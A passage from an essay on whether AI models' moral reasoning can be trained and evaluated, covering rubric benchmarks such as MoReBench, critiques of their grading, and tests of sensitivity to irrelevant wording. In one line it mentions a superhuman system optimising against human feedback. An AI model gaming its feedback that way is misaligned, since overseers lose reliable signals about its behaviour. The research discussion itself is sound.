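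Carlsmith mainly proposes looking at the process as well as the output. A researcher who can't fully check a colleague's argument may still have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right, but she usually lacks such evidence about a model. Developers could gather some of this evidence by studying how models behave where answers are checkable, how that behaviour carries over to other questions, and what happens inside the models. But as Carlsmith acknowledges in the later essay, ethics is harder than most conceptual research. Researchers can test a forecasting method on old or short-term predictions, but ethical claims never get feedback of this kind, and philosophers' eventual consensus might be wrong.

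Dai replied to that essay that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, lacks a trustworthy foundation, and would not stay reliable if a superhuman system optimised against it. He added that much of human philosophy must be mistaken, because philosophers contradict each other so much. If so, training a model to reason as people do would reproduce many of those mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. In one plan from the post, philosophers would grade models on skill, whether or not they agreed with the models' conclusions. The best models would then grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian and the ideal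 utilitarian might be equally skilled. If they are, this process would lead to both views.

In the other plan, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several systems to form beliefs in different ways, for example by giving intuitions more or less weight. They would see which system did best on questions with known answers, then trust it on questions without known answers. This would expose a method that is careless with evidence, but not a wrong starting assumption about pigs, since a system could forecast elections and prove theorems perfectly while giving animal suffering no weight.

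### Grading the reasons

Researchers have begun to test models' moral reasoning by grading the reasons as well as the verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. In the pig example, a response might get +3 for considering whether another method would work and −3 for advising the laboratory to mislead its regulator. A language model judges which criteria a response meets.

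To check the marking, two experts independently judged whether responses to 100 of the dilemmas met each criterion. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.75), but it was about what the responses mentioned, not what they should have mentioned. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria by editing the first expert's list instead of writing an independent one.

The researchers also had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers wanted this result so as not to favour one side. But if one conclusion in each pair is wrong, reasoning that leads to it scores about as well on the criteria as reasoning that leads to the right one.

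A low score is also hard to interpret, since even these experts fell well short of full marks. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own rule about how general they should be. Rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average, although the models' responses were the same. They also gave models the task the experts had done, which was to write the criteria. The table shows how much of the experts' criteria each model's list covered, and how the same model scored when it simply answered:

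| Model | Coverage by its own criteria | Score for its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have far more knowledge of what matters morally than appears in their answers. This is plausible, but the list from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that listing considerations may just be easy, or that the automated judge may score too generously. Zhu and Lazar accept that weighing considerations in an answer is a different ability from listing them.

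A grader can use a rubric to detect that a model ignored an affected person, contradicted itself or recommended something without giving a reason. *MoReBench* also has 150 examples that ask for reasoning within a particular theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. The standard for these is firmer, because even people who reject a theory can work out what it implies. But a model that reasons faithfully from Bentham's utilitarianism will still reach the wrong conclusion about a case if the theory is wrong about it.

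### Changing the wording

Researchers can also test a model's reasoning without agreeing on the right answer, by changing something that should make no difference and seeing whether the model's judgement changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant emotional images and stories to moral questions. This shifted models' judgements by over 30 per cent, even in clear cases. People have similar weaknesses, and the paper cites evidence that the smell of cinnamon rolls can affect their moral judgements.

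*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. In 37.9 per cent of the disputes, judgements stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the researchers changed the narrative point of view. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a reader should allow for what a person leaves out when telling her own story. But if the facts are the same in both versions, the test shows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, though not which one.

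A model could pass such tests by ignoring what it reads, so researchers also need to test changes that should alter its answer. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people judged campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners to be much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. Four older models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral, although they had matched human judgements well on a set of familiar scenarios.

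A model that gave animal suffering no weight could pass every test that changes only irrelevant wording, because its verdict on a case about suffering pigs would never change. To detect the problem, a researcher would need to change something that should affect the verdict, such as doubling the pigs' pain, and she would have to assume that their pain counts. If she replaced the pigs with dogs, she would have to decide whether species is morally relevant, which is part of what she wanted the model to work out.
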